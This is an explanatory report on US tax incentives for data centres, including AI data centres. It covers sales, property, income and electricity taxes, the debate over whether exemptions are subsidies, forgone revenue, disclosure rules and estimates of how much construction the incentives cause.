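# Tax incentives for data centres and responsibility for their environmental costs

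## How data centres are taxed and what the incentives remove

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. Email, card payments, film streaming and AI systems all run in them. Most US states and many counties try to attract data centres with tax incentives, which are tax reductions offered to bring in or keep an investment. Data centres use electricity and water that other people also need, and they can add noise and exhaust fumes to a neighbourhood. Much of the public dispute is about whether the incentives cause data centres to be built, and whether the firms or the governments that invited them should be responsible for the harm. Both questions depend on how much tax a data centre would owe without incentives and how much of that the incentives remove.

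### What the firms build and buy

A data centre looks like a warehouse from the outside. It contains racks of servers (the computers that process data), storage drives and network hardware, along with chillers to remove heat and diesel generators for power cuts. People in the industry describe its size by the electrical power it needs. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission, puts a small site at 5 to 20 megawatts (MW) and a large one at 100 MW or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW.

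An AI data centre is equipped mainly to train or run AI models. Its servers contain graphics processing units, chips that perform many calculations at once and use more electricity than ordinary processors. Training can also proceed despite delays in moving data to and from users, so a training site, unlike a bank's payment system, can be far from any city. Firms can therefore choose where to build these sites partly on the basis of tax.

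Who owns the servers also affects how the incentives work. A hyperscale data centre is a very large site that a cloud or AI company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, uses for its own computing, whether it owns or leases the building. A colocation data centre belongs to a landlord who rents out space and power, often to 20 or more firms that bring their own machines. Banks and insurers also run private "enterprise" data centres, a shrinking part of the market. Tax relief for the landlord alone would miss most of the expensive equipment in a colocation site. States therefore often let tenants claim relief too if the landlord qualifies, according to Tax Notes (2023), a publication for tax professionals.

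Most data centre investment goes on equipment. Operators in Virginia reported investing $48.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, including $33.2 billion for tax-exempt equipment and software and about $14.3 billion for land, site works and buildings, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The department did not check these figures, but JLARC found the same equipment share, 68%, in operators' reports for 2021 to 2023.

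The example campus is a hypothetical AI data centre that we use to illustrate how large the taxes are. It draws 100 MW on average, holds $3 billion of equipment that its owner replaces every five years, and is in a place with a 6% sales tax.

### Sales tax, and why the exemption recurs

A state charges sales tax on goods bought there and use tax, normally at the same rate, on goods brought in untaxed from elsewhere. Use tax stops a firm from avoiding sales tax by ordering its servers from another state. A sales and use tax exemption is the most common US incentive for data centres. In *VT Data Center Overview*, a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures, McWard (2026) counted 37 states with dedicated data-centre incentives in February 2026. All 37 had a sales tax exemption, 11 exempted electricity and five offered property tax abatements.

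State legislatures write these exemptions, and the exempt goods differ by state. Virginia exempts servers, routers, chillers, backup generators and the software that makes the hardware work, but not software sold separately or general building improvements. Georgia also exempts some construction materials but excludes printers, paper and mouse pads, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for the state's auditors. Illinois exempts building materials and adds an income tax credit worth 20% of construction workers' wages, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026), a Fortune report.

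At a 6% tax rate, the exemption saves the owner of the example campus $180 million on $3 billion of equipment. The owner replaces the equipment every five years, so the saving averages $36 million a year. The 6% rate is realistic, since the savings that Virginia operators reported for 2025 come to 5.9% of their exempt purchases.

The replacement cycle deserves more attention than the tax rate. Buildings, switchgear and cooling plant last 20 years or more, but servers are replaced much sooner. The Virginia Department of Taxation uses five years as the industry's rule of thumb and notes that more companies are stretching it. *State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak, 2025) gives five to six years for ordinary cloud computing and often only three for AI. Its publisher, the Tax Foundation, is a think tank that wants sales taxes to fall on consumers and not on business equipment. The example campus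 would save $60 million a year on a three-year cycle and $30 million on a six-year cycle. JLARC found that companies usually weigh the cost of a site over 15 to 20 years. On a five-year cycle, that means three or four rounds of purchases and $540 million to $720 million in sales tax savings, at constant prices and without discounting.

These savings depend on exempting replacement equipment as well as the first purchase. Virginia's law expressly exempts equipment that a firm buys to upgrade or replace the original batch, but a legislature could choose otherwise. In April 2026, Washington state voted to end the exemption for replacement servers at existing data centres from that July, according to Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026). An exemption for first purchases only would save the example campus $180 million once.

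A state that waives its own sales tax often waives local sales tax too. Virginia's sales tax consists of 4.3% for the state, 1% for the locality and between 0.7% and 1.7% for the region, and the exemption removes all three parts. Where the regional part is lowest, the total is 6%, so the $180 million would divide into $129 million of state revenue, $30 million of local revenue and $21 million for the region. In Texas, many data centres can buy equipment free of state sales tax, but relief from the local tax requires $500 million of investment, a contract for 20 MW of transmission capacity and 40 jobs.

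### Property tax

Counties, cities and other local bodies charge property tax on land and buildings every year. In many states they also charge it on movable business equipment, which tax codes call "tangible personal property", so a server can be subject to sales tax when it is bought and property tax each year afterwards. The assessor starts from the purchase price and reduces it as the equipment ages. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has about half of that state's data centres, counts 50% of a computer's cost as taxable in the first year and ten percentage points less each year until the share reaches 10%. Santa Clara County in California starts at 73% and falls to 30% by the third year.

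Local governments reduce property tax on data centres in two ways. The first is an abatement, which lowers the tax for a set number of years. According to Walczak, development authorities in Georgia regularly abate the tax on equipment for up to ten years, and Nebraska's main business incentive can remove it for up to 15. Alabama law allows abatements of 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the size of the investment. In the second, a county sets a low tax rate for computer equipment or writes down its taxable value quickly, and every data centre in the county benefits without having to negotiate.

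Low local taxes on computer equipment can be worth more to a data centre than the state sales tax exemption. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would generate between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in local tax over five years, depending on the Virginia locality. For the $3 billion of equipment at the example campus, the range would be about $8 million to $216 million per replacement cycle. The difference between the lowest and highest totals exceeds the $180 million that the sales tax exemption saves.

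### Income tax and federal depreciation

A firm pays corporate income tax on profit and can deduct the cost of its equipment with or without an incentive. Ordinary depreciation spreads the deduction over several years, while accelerated depreciation lets the firm take it sooner. Federal law now permanently allows a firm to deduct the whole cost of machinery and equipment in the year of purchase. Eighteen states follow this rule in their own income taxes, by Walczak's count, and most of the others that tax corporate income keep to an older five-year schedule.

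If the owner of the example campus pays the federal rate of 21%, deducting $3 billion at once cuts its tax by $630 million in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would cut its tax by $126 million a year, for the same total. The firm gains by getting the money earlier, which is worth about $77 million per cycle if it discounts future money at 7% a year. Only a company with large profits elsewhere can get this benefit straight away, because a new stand-alone data centre has no first-year profit to deduct from. The federal rule applies in every state and to every industry that buys machinery, so it makes equipment cheaper across the country but gives a firm no reason to prefer Virginia to Ohio.

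State income taxes can affect where companies build data centres, because states use a formula to divide up a company's taxable profit. Most states now base this formula mainly or only on where the company makes its sales, so a new data centre may not raise the company's income tax bill there at all. Virginia still counts property and payroll, so a data centre there increases the share of its owner's profit that the state taxes.

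### Electricity tax

Many states apply sales tax or a separate excise to the electricity that businesses buy. North Carolina exempts qualifying data centres from it, and Tennessee charges them a reduced rate. The sums are smaller than one might expect for buildings that use so much power. Walczak estimated the yearly tax for a 32 MW data centre in a dozen places, and the highest figure was $1.7 million, in Atlanta. At the same rate per megawatt the example campus would owe about $5 million a year, a seventh of what it saves on equipment. (Some states also allow data centres special electricity prices. Those are a matter of utility rates, not of tax.)

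### The same data centre in twelve places

The estimate for Atlanta comes from Walczak's model of the taxes that the same data centre would face in each of 12 US locations. The modelled data centre costs $1 billion, with $225 million for the building and $775 million for the equipment, and makes a yearly profit of $33 million before tax. The table gives the yearly amounts once the site is established and replacing equipment on a regular schedule.

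| Location | Land and buildings | Equipment (property tax) | Equipment (sales tax) | Electricity | Income and gross receipts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, California | 7.1 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 22.1 |
| Elk Grove, Illinois | 18.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13.0 |
| Irving, Texas | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 1.9 | 8.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
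| Phoenix, Arizona | 5.9 | 3.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Quincy, Washington | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Papillion, Nebraska | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Columbus, Ohio | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

*State and local tax per year in $ million, from Walczak; rounding affects some totals. Federal tax and tax owed to other states are not included.*

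These are the taxes that remain after incentives, assuming the data centre obtains every exemption routinely open to a site of its size. Only Santa Clara charges sales tax on the equipment, and that tax makes up more than half of its total. Without it, Santa Clara's total would be about $10 million, in the middle of the table. But a sales tax exemption does not guarantee a low total. The 11 places with no sales tax on equipment differ by up to $15.6 million a year, which is more than Santa Clara's entire sales tax. Elk Grove exempts the servers, but its tax on land and buildings brings its total close to Santa Clara's.

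The state waives its tax on the servers in Loudoun County's data centres, but the county collects $8.5 million a year in tax on them.

The totals are quite different in the first year, when all the equipment arrives at once. Santa Clara's is $86.8 million. In Atlanta, where an abatement covers the early years, the total is $7.4 million, lower than in later years.

The model also provides a check on the example campus. At the average US sales tax rate of 7.52%, Walczak puts the sales tax on the model data centre at $58.3 million in the first year and $9.7 million in each later year. The tax falls because the owner replaces only about a sixth of the equipment, by value, in a normal year. Servers make up three quarters of the value and last five years, while the batteries, chillers and generators last 10 to 25. For a 100 MW site taxed at 6%, the $9.7 million would become about $24 million. The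 example campus saves $36 million a year, 50% more, because it has $30 million of equipment per megawatt, compared with $24 million in the model, and replaces all of it every five years. The higher figure seems the better guide for a site full of expensive AI chips, though $24 million is a fair estimate for a more conventional one.

### How a firm qualifies

In Virginia, a firm signs a memorandum of understanding with the state's Economic Development Partnership. It commits to investing at least $150 million and creating at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the average local wage or more. In economically distressed areas the minimum falls to $75 million and 10 jobs, though very few data centres have used this lower minimum. After signing, the firm and its tenants buy their equipment untaxed and report jobs, wages, investment and tax savings to the agency each year.

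Georgia runs its scheme through the tax authorities. The operator applies to the state revenue commissioner for a certificate, and the commitments depend on the population of the county:

| County population | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | $25 million | 5 |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | $75 million | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | $250 million | 25 |

A job counts if it is for at least 30 hours a week and pays at least 110% of the county's average wage. The firm has seven years to reach the investment minimum, and equipment that already receives a property tax abatement does not count towards it. The commissioner may also require a performance bond of up to $20 million, which the firm loses if it misses the investment minimum. Justice and Shepherd give the example of Madison County (population 29,624), where a firm would qualify by investing $25 million and creating five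 jobs that pay $775 a week.

A large AI project can meet most of these requirements easily. The first round of equipment at the example campus costs 20 times Virginia's investment minimum and 12 times Georgia's highest minimum, and the largest possible bond is a ninth of the tax that the exemption would save in the first cycle. A single building could fall short of the job requirements, since a typical one of 250,000 square feet has only about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. A campus of several buildings is less likely to fall short.

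In other states, Hong found minimum investment requirements ranging from $2 million in parts of Maryland to $450 million in Kentucky. In August 2025, Florida restricted its exemption to sites with at least 100 MW of computing load. Tax Notes reported that the tax relief commonly lasts 10 to 20 years and has no end date in some states.

### Who decides what

Congress sets the federal depreciation rules. A state legislature writes the sales tax exemption, including its thresholds and expiry date, and an agency applies it to particular firms. Some agencies have more discretion than others. *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable, reports that Ohio's Tax Credit Authority can grant a full or partial exemption within statutory limits, and that the governor announced in May 2026 that the authority would stop considering new applications. The county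 or city controls zoning and the local property tax.

In Virginia, the agencies that deal with the physical effects of data centres do not grant the tax exemption. The State Corporation Commission regulates electric utilities and approves new power plants and transmission lines, and the Department of Environmental Quality issues permits for diesel generators and large water withdrawals. The agency that grants the exemption considers only investment, jobs and wages, unless the legislature has attached environmental conditions. Counties have a strong reason to approve sites because data centres can bring in substantial revenue (31% of local revenue in Loudoun), while the power lines and generating plants that serve them may be in another county.

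### How many states offer incentives

Sources usually put the number of US states with tax incentives for data centres in 2026 at 38. McWard (2026) gave that number in *Data Centers* in May, up from 37 in February, and Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives* gives "at least 38". Among other counts, JLARC found 34 states with a sales tax exemption in late 2024, and Hong put the figure at nearly three quarters of all states in September 2026. CBPP, a think tank critical of the incentives, counted 40 in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026).

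The counts differ partly because legislatures keep changing the laws. Maine repealed its incentives in 2026, and governors in Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused theirs, so those three states still have the laws but no new firm can use them. Definitions account for more of the difference. CBPP includes any "sort of subsidy", including special utility rates and income tax credits. Many states also have older, general exemptions for business equipment, which data centres can use without a special application but which a count of dedicated data-centre laws leaves out. Such a count also leaves out Oregon, which has no sales tax to waive. JLARC counted four states without a sales tax, and a firm buying servers there pays no sales tax, just as it would in a state with a full exemption.

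## Whether a tax exemption is a subsidy

Critics call Virginia's sales tax exemption for large data centres a subsidy, but not Oregon's lack of a sales tax, because Virginia normally taxes computers. Stanley Surrey, a law professor who ran tax policy at the US Treasury in the 1960s, used comparisons of this kind to develop the concept of a tax expenditure, which is revenue that a government gives up by departing from its normal tax rules. He argued that waiving a firm's tax has the same effect on the budget as collecting the tax and sending the firm a cheque for the same amount, though legislators rarely examine the waiver and would debate the cheque at length.

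An exemption can be counted as a tax expenditure only once somebody has decided which tax rules are normal. The Texas Comptroller's *Tax Exemptions & Tax Incidence Report* values every exemption, exclusion and discount in the taxes it covers, and the total for fiscal 2025 is $98.14 billion. That includes $9.68 billion for manufacturers' raw materials, $4.3 billion for food eaten at home and $4.54 billion for motor fuels. Texas taxes motor fuels under a separate law, so it would be odd to call their exemption a subsidy to drivers. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026) points out that Virginia, by contrast, did not analyse factory machinery as a tax expenditure when it studied its sales tax exemptions between 2007 and 2011.

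Under the Texas method, the owner of the example campus receives a tax expenditure of $180 million with each round of equipment. If servers should instead be treated like the factory machinery that Virginia left out, the owner receives no tax expenditure, and a state that taxed the servers would be imposing a $180 million penalty.

### The case against calling it a subsidy

Walczak wrote the paper for the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. The paper argues that a sales tax should fall on final consumption, that servers are production equipment, that a tax on such equipment accumulates along the supply chain, and that most states already exempt equivalent factory machinery. If all four premises hold, exempting servers from sales tax is ordinary treatment.

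The first premise is based on a result that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. It applies to a government that has to raise money and can set a separate tax rate on everything households buy or sell, in an economy where firms keep no untaxed pure profit, meaning profit beyond a normal return on capital. Under these conditions, the best tax system leaves firms' choices about how to produce undistorted, which rules out taxes on sales between firms. A tax on servers, for example, makes a server cost its buyer more than it costs to make. Some firms respond by running old machines too long, or by paying people to do what a machine would do more cheaply, so the economy produces less from the same resources. The government could avoid this waste by taxing final goods instead, at rates that leave households facing the same prices.

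Real states do not fully meet either condition. Households get search engines and social media free, so a tax on final sales misses these services. Walczak estimates that they make up about 15% of what data centres produce, though he admits the figure is rough. He replies that a tax on servers would also fall on the other 85%, which seems a fair answer. The condition about profit is harder to meet because some of the largest buyers of servers are among the world's most profitable companies, but a state could tax those profits more directly.

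The second premise is hard to dispute. Households do not buy racks of servers, and a data centre uses them to produce storage and computing that it sells or gives to others.

Economists call the piling up in the third premise "pyramiding". If a product sells for $1,000 before tax, and $100 of that pays for servers somewhere along the supply chain, a 6% tax on the final sale raises $60. If the state also taxes the servers, they cost $106. Assuming that firms pass on the whole cost, the price before tax rises to $1,006, the tax on the final sale rises to $60.36, and the customer bears $66.36 in tax. The customer therefore pays a rate of 6.6%, although the receipt shows 6%. Goods that need more computing carry more of this hidden tax, and even groceries, which most states deliberately exempt from sales tax, carry some. Countries with a value-added tax avoid the problem by letting each firm reclaim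 the tax on its purchases, and hardly anyone calls that refund a subsidy.

Of the 45 states with a sales tax, Walczak counts 41 that exempt manufacturing machinery "by right", which means that a manufacturer needs no agreement and doesn't have to promise jobs. The 41 include Alabama and Mississippi, which charge a reduced rate of 1.5%. Only New York and West Virginia exempt every data centre by right. Nobody is campaigning against the Texas exemption for machinery and materials used in manufacturing, which is worth $11.5 billion a year, many times what data centres save.

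Walczak gives a historical explanation for the difference. Legislators wrote the factory exemptions for firms that make physical goods, and the definitions did not fit servers. In the late 2000s, when Virginia was losing data centres to North Carolina and other states, its lawmakers added an exemption as part of an incentive package with contracts and targets. Other states copied that structure. *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, takes much the same view of the equipment exemptions but is harsher about how politicians promoted them. It recommends keeping the exemptions that factories also get and repealing any favour that other businesses don't get, unless it has its own justification.

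### The case for calling it one

LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) argue in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* that data-centre companies are the end users of their equipment and would normally pay sales tax on it under states' existing rules. Both authors work for Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to cancel these exemptions. Being the end user is weak evidence of a subsidy by itself, because a manufacturer is also the end user of a lathe. The terms of the exemptions are better evidence.

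Most states restrict the relief to large projects. Ohio requires $100 million of investment and Texas at least $200 million. Firms must also make commitments in return, such as creating jobs. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that state officials told a Senate hearing they had audited 20 of 138 qualified data centres and found six in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs. Those six must pay back the waived tax. By contrast, a Texas manufacturer that misses a hiring target keeps its tax exemption on machinery.

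Ohio's Tax Credit Authority, a five-member board, chooses the percentage of each data centre's sales tax exemption. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* reports that the board gave Crusoe Energy Systems a 50% exemption for ten years on a $444 million data centre in Springfield. Amazon, Google and Meta have full exemptions for 40 years, according to Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026), a joint study with Good Jobs First. If servers were simply outside the scope of the sales tax, the board would have no tax to reduce.

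The industry defends the exemption mostly as an incentive. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told the Texas hearing that repeal would endanger the state's rise as a market for data centres. He may be right, but he is defending the exemption as a good incentive, while Walczak argues that it is not an incentive at all.

Policy Matters Ohio calculates that if Ohio had collected the tax in 2025 and spent it in the usual proportions, its traditional public schools would have received $374 million more, or about $262 per pupil. Walczak replies that the growth of data centres has not cost Ohio any revenue, and notes that the state's general fund grew from $34.19 billion in fiscal 2021 to an estimated $46.57 billion in fiscal 2027. That growth is irrelevant, since the fund could have grown more. Walczak's stronger argument is that the tax was never properly due, which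 depends on the choice of baseline. Reason Foundation's published testimony, *Texas' data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026), objects to the word "cost" for a separate reason that holds whatever the right baseline is. It argues that repeal would probably drive some purchases out of Texas, and the state cannot tax those.

Some of the money also returns as other taxes, though often to a different government. JLARC's staff calculated in November 2026 that Virginia's exemption returned 22 cents of state revenue per dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The Virginia Department of Taxation expects the data centres that claimed the exemption in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to generate $3.6 billion of local revenue over five years, about twice the $1.7 billion it expects for the state. How much of this revenue would have come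 without the exemption is a separate question. A county can therefore see the exemption as a good bargain even when the state sees it as a subsidy to the data centre.

### The same server in a small firm

An accountant who buys a $10,000 server in a state with a 6% sales tax pays $600 in tax. The owner of the example campus buys thousands of the same model and pays no sales tax. Both use the servers to produce services for customers, so the arguments about final consumption and pyramiding apply to the accountant too. They also apply to a small data-centre operator with $50 million of equipment, which falls below Virginia's investment minimum, pays $3 million in tax, and competes for tenants with landlords who pay none.

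A two-person machine shop gets the factory exemption on its first lathe, so the comparison with factories does not justify size limits for data centres. Walczak and Reason Foundation agree. Walczak wants states to exempt all data centres, and Reason Foundation wants them to exempt all businesses.

A partial exemption also creates some of the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees wanted to avoid. If the accountant pays $106 for a server that costs a cloud company $100, some offices will rent computing that they could have produced more cheaply themselves without the tax. Exempting only the largest buyers removes one distortion and adds another, and the theorem alone doesn't show whether the result is an improvement.

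The word "subsidy" therefore fits the size limits better than the exemption of servers itself. A hyperscale data centre is treated roughly the same as a factory, but it gets a 6% price advantage over a smaller owner of identical machines because the legislature chose to favour large projects. New York and West Virginia exempt the equipment of every data centre, so neither state gives large data centres this advantage over smaller ones.

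### How much revenue states forgo

Forgone revenue is the tax that exempt purchases would have yielded if firms had made them anyway and paid tax on them. It therefore sets an upper limit on what repeal could raise, and it is the figure that most headlines report. These are recent figures for four of the largest markets:

| State | Period | Forgone revenue | Taxes included | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
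| Georgia | Fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion | State and local | State estimate |
| Ohio | 2025 | $2.0 billion | State ($1.57 billion) and local ($446 million) | Tax department figures |
| Virginia | Fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion | State, regional and local | Operators' own reports |
| Texas | Fiscal 2026 | $1.3 billion | State | Forecast from January 2025 |

The Georgia figure comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026), and the Ohio figures come from Signal Ohio (2026). The Texas forecast comes from a Good Jobs First press release that AutoInformed reprinted. That forecast is almost certainly too low, because Texas had approved 59 more data centres by July 2026 and expected to add about ten a month.

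Other figures for the same states differ from these, mostly because they cover different things. Bloomberg Government reported that Virginia's exemption cost the state $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. That figure probably leaves out the 1% local tax, which is a sixth of the 6% total, or about $320 million of the $1.94 billion. Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reported JLARC's total of $4.05 billion for the five years to June 2025. That total must also exclude some local or regional tax, because the last three years alone come to $4.16 billion with those taxes included.

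The larger figures for Texas cover two years. The Texas Tribune's $3.2 billion is a forecast for a two-year budget. Warner and Thornton (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, cite $3.3 billion from the July hearing, which is probably a version of the same forecast. According to Reason's testimony, supporters of repeal claim that Texas loses over $3 billion every year, about double the annual average in the official forecast.

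Georgia is more complicated because it has two overlapping exemptions. One is for large data centres, and the other is for companies in certain industries, including data centres, that buy more than $15 million of computers. An analysis for the Georgia General Assembly estimates the state revenue lost through the data-centre exemption alone at $625 million in 2026. The $2.5 billion covers both exemptions, includes about $1.1 billion of local tax, and may include tax on computers that companies in other industries bought.

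The smallest Georgia figure is an estimate of what repeal would raise, not of forgone revenue. According to the Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget, ending both exemptions for data centres would raise between $365 million and $479 million of state revenue in fiscal 2027, and up to $875 million by 2031. Unlike forgone revenue, which by definition excludes changes in behaviour, such an estimate has to allow for firms that would buy less or buy elsewhere.

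### Why the forecasts missed

In late 2024, Ohio's tax department forecast that the exemption would cost the state $136 million in 2025. The actual figure was almost 12 times as high. Texas officials forecast $130 million for fiscal 2025 and raised that to $1 billion within two years. Warner and Thornton note that fiscal analysts had expected "no significant fiscal impact" when Texas enacted its exemption in 2013 and expanded it in 2015. Georgia's estimate for fiscal 2026 rose from $327 million to $2.5 billion in eight months.

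AI spending surprised most people, and the design of the exemptions meant that this unexpected spending directly reduced tax revenue. LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state that capped the relief for one site or for the whole programme, so the cost is the tax rate times whatever the firms decide to buy. In 2014 Ohio expected to waive $77 million on $1.1 billion of investment by Amazon, or 7%. Its agreement with Amazon covers the whole state and sets no limit, and by late 2024 Amazon was planning to invest $23 billion by 2029. At 7%, the state would waive $1.6 billion. Policy Matters Ohio likewise puts the likely cost at about 20 times the original estimate, and the extra relief needed no further approval.

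Ohio's forecasters also relied on past history (Fortune, 2026), but fewer than ten companies had claimed the exemption before 2024. The tax department told CBS News that taxpayer confidentiality prevents it from releasing totals for those years (*Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*). Legislators were using the department's forecasts to write two-year budgets. According to News 5 Cleveland, the data-centre exemption is now Ohio's second-largest sales tax break, after the one for manufacturers at about $2.5 billion a year.

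Some revisions correct an undercount rather than reflect growth. Virginia raised its figure for the revenue it had given up in fiscal 2022 from $81 million to $411 million a year later. The fiscal year was already over, and the figure rose because the state had changed its method.

### What states have to disclose

The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), a private body that sets accounting rules for US state and local governments, issued Statement 77 in 2015. It requires governments that follow GASB standards to disclose the revenue they lose to tax abatements in a note to their annual financial reports. Under this rule, a tax reduction is an abatement only if it results from an agreement in which the government promises to give up tax it could otherwise collect and the other party promises to do something that benefits the government or its citizens, such as investing or hiring.

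Statement 77's definition avoids most of the dispute over the ideal tax base because it depends on whether the taxpayer has promised something in return. It does not cover a manufacturer who buys an exempt lathe, since the manufacturer has promised nothing. A data-centre operator who signs Virginia's memorandum of understanding fits the definition closely. LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that data-centre exemptions in general meet it. Their argument is strongest for signed contracts like those in Virginia and Ohio, and less clear where a firm only has to show that it meets conditions in a statute.

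According to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026), Good Jobs First found 14 states that do not report how much revenue they lose to data-centre incentives: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. The group considers most of these omissions breaches of GASB's standards. Some states have released partial figures. Indiana has since disclosed that it had lost $655 million as of 2025, and more than 83% of that year's benefit went to Amazon. Iowa publishes a figure every five years, and its last one, about $150 million for 2020, predates the AI boom. Illinois reported $371 million for 2023 and then, as Hong notes, stopped giving an annual figure.

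Some of these states never required firms to report their savings, and others have privacy laws that forbid publication when only a few companies benefit, so nobody can give a reliable national total for forgone revenue. Even where totals exist, states often don't name the recipients. Good Jobs First found that only 11 of at least 36 states do, according to Forward Kentucky's *Most states don't disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds*.

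### A neutral tax and pollution

Walczak may be right that no state should tax servers, but the argument for leaving them untaxed concerns what firms pay each other for equipment. It does not apply to external costs, which are harms that an activity does to others and that its price does not include. A charge on diesel exhaust would not be the kind of production tax that Diamond and Mirrlees ruled out, because its purpose would be to make the firm's costs include the harm it does to its neighbours.

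If the state repealed the exemption, as critics want, the owner of the example campus would pay $180 million in tax on each round of servers, whether the campus ran on wind power or on gas turbines next to a school. The tax might lead the owner to buy fewer servers, but it would give the owner no reason to choose wind power over gas. Ohio's exemption can also cover the private gas-fired plants that some developers build for their data centres, as would an exemption for all production equipment. In 2026, Virginia's legislature kept its exemption and put a new tax on the electricity that data centres consume. Electricity use reflects the burden on other people better than server prices do, but a tax at one rate per kilowatt-hour still treats clean and dirty power the same.

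## How much construction the incentives cause

A state loses the full value of a tax exemption on a data centre that would have come anyway, but loses nothing on one that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because it would never have collected that tax. Whether an exemption pays for itself therefore depends heavily on the but-for share, which is the share of investment that would not have come without the incentive. Estimates of this share for data centres range from 24% to 90%, and some advocates on either side effectively assume 0% or 100% in their calculations.

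Nobody can directly observe what share of data centre construction the incentives cause, because nobody sees what a company would have done without the tax relief. The company signs the same agreement with the state whether or not the relief changed its decision. Asking the company doesn't settle the matter, since admitting that it would have come anyway would give the state a reason to withdraw the offer. In 2009 Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia. According to Justice and Shepherd, Apple indicated that it preferred Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Outsiders can't tell from these events whether the incentive won the project or Apple had preferred North Carolina all along and bargained well.

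### Virginia's 90%

The best-known estimate, from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), is that Virginia's exemption caused 90% of the activity at the data centres that use it. The Virginia Department of Taxation still uses that figure, and notes that a later JLARC analysis put it as high as 100%.

Economists working for JLARC estimated the but-for share using a scale, rather than by comparing places with and without an exemption. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, had developed the scale from research on incentives across the country. The more of a firm's costs an incentive covers, the higher the but-for share on the scale. JLARC's economists calculated that the roughly $400 million of tax that firms saved between fiscal 2010 and 2017 equalled 21% of those data centres' estimated operating costs over 20 years. For 21%,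 the scale gave a but-for share of "up to 90 percent". JLARC then used 90% as if it were the central estimate in its own calculations of jobs and revenue.

The 21% looks wrong for this purpose. A sales tax of about 6% cannot amount to 21% of a firm's total costs, even if the firm buys only servers. The figure is possible only if "operating costs" leave out most of the spending on buildings and equipment. If $400 million is 21% of the total, the total is $1.9 billion, but other figures in the same study imply that these firms had invested about $11.6 billion by mid-2017. JLARC put the exemption at $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, or 3.3%. Using 3.3% would give a much lower but-for share on any scale that rises with the size of the incentive.

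JLARC also acknowledged that the scale ignores every other reason for choosing a site. Before Virginia passed its first exemption in 2008, Northern Virginia already had a major internet exchange point dating from the 1990s, a dense fibre network, fairly cheap power and the federal government as a nearby customer. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption decided between sites with similar costs, which is plausible but doesn't show how often costs were similar. Investment grew after each expansion of the exemption, but cloud computing was growing at the same time, and JLARC called this evidence only suggestive. About 28% of the investment that firms announced appears to have come from data centres that did not use the exemption.

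Bartik's own 2018 review of research on business incentives in general concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2% to 25% of the firms that receive it. He thought many of the underlying studies were biased towards finding too large an effect. The data-centre exemption could well have more influence than a typical incentive, because data centres buy so much equipment and can choose among many states. But raising the estimate from 25% to 90% depends on the 21% figure.

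### Georgia and Minnesota

In 2022, so few firms had used Georgia's exemption that confidentiality rules prevented the state from publishing any of their tax data. Hardee, Hill and Shepherd (2022), who evaluated the exemption at the University of Georgia, therefore used Virginia's but-for share of 90%. By 2025, the university had records of 34 data centres that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and a commercial database of data centres in all 50 states. Justice and Shepherd used these to estimate a but-for share of 30% for Georgia.

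The researchers used a fixed-effects regression to estimate how far data-centre activity depends on having an exemption. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as Georgia's low risk of earthquakes. The model also adjusts for electricity prices, the availability of labour and wages in the industry, which change over time. The researchers measured activity by employment, which they had to estimate from floor area and the usual number of workers per thousand square feet.

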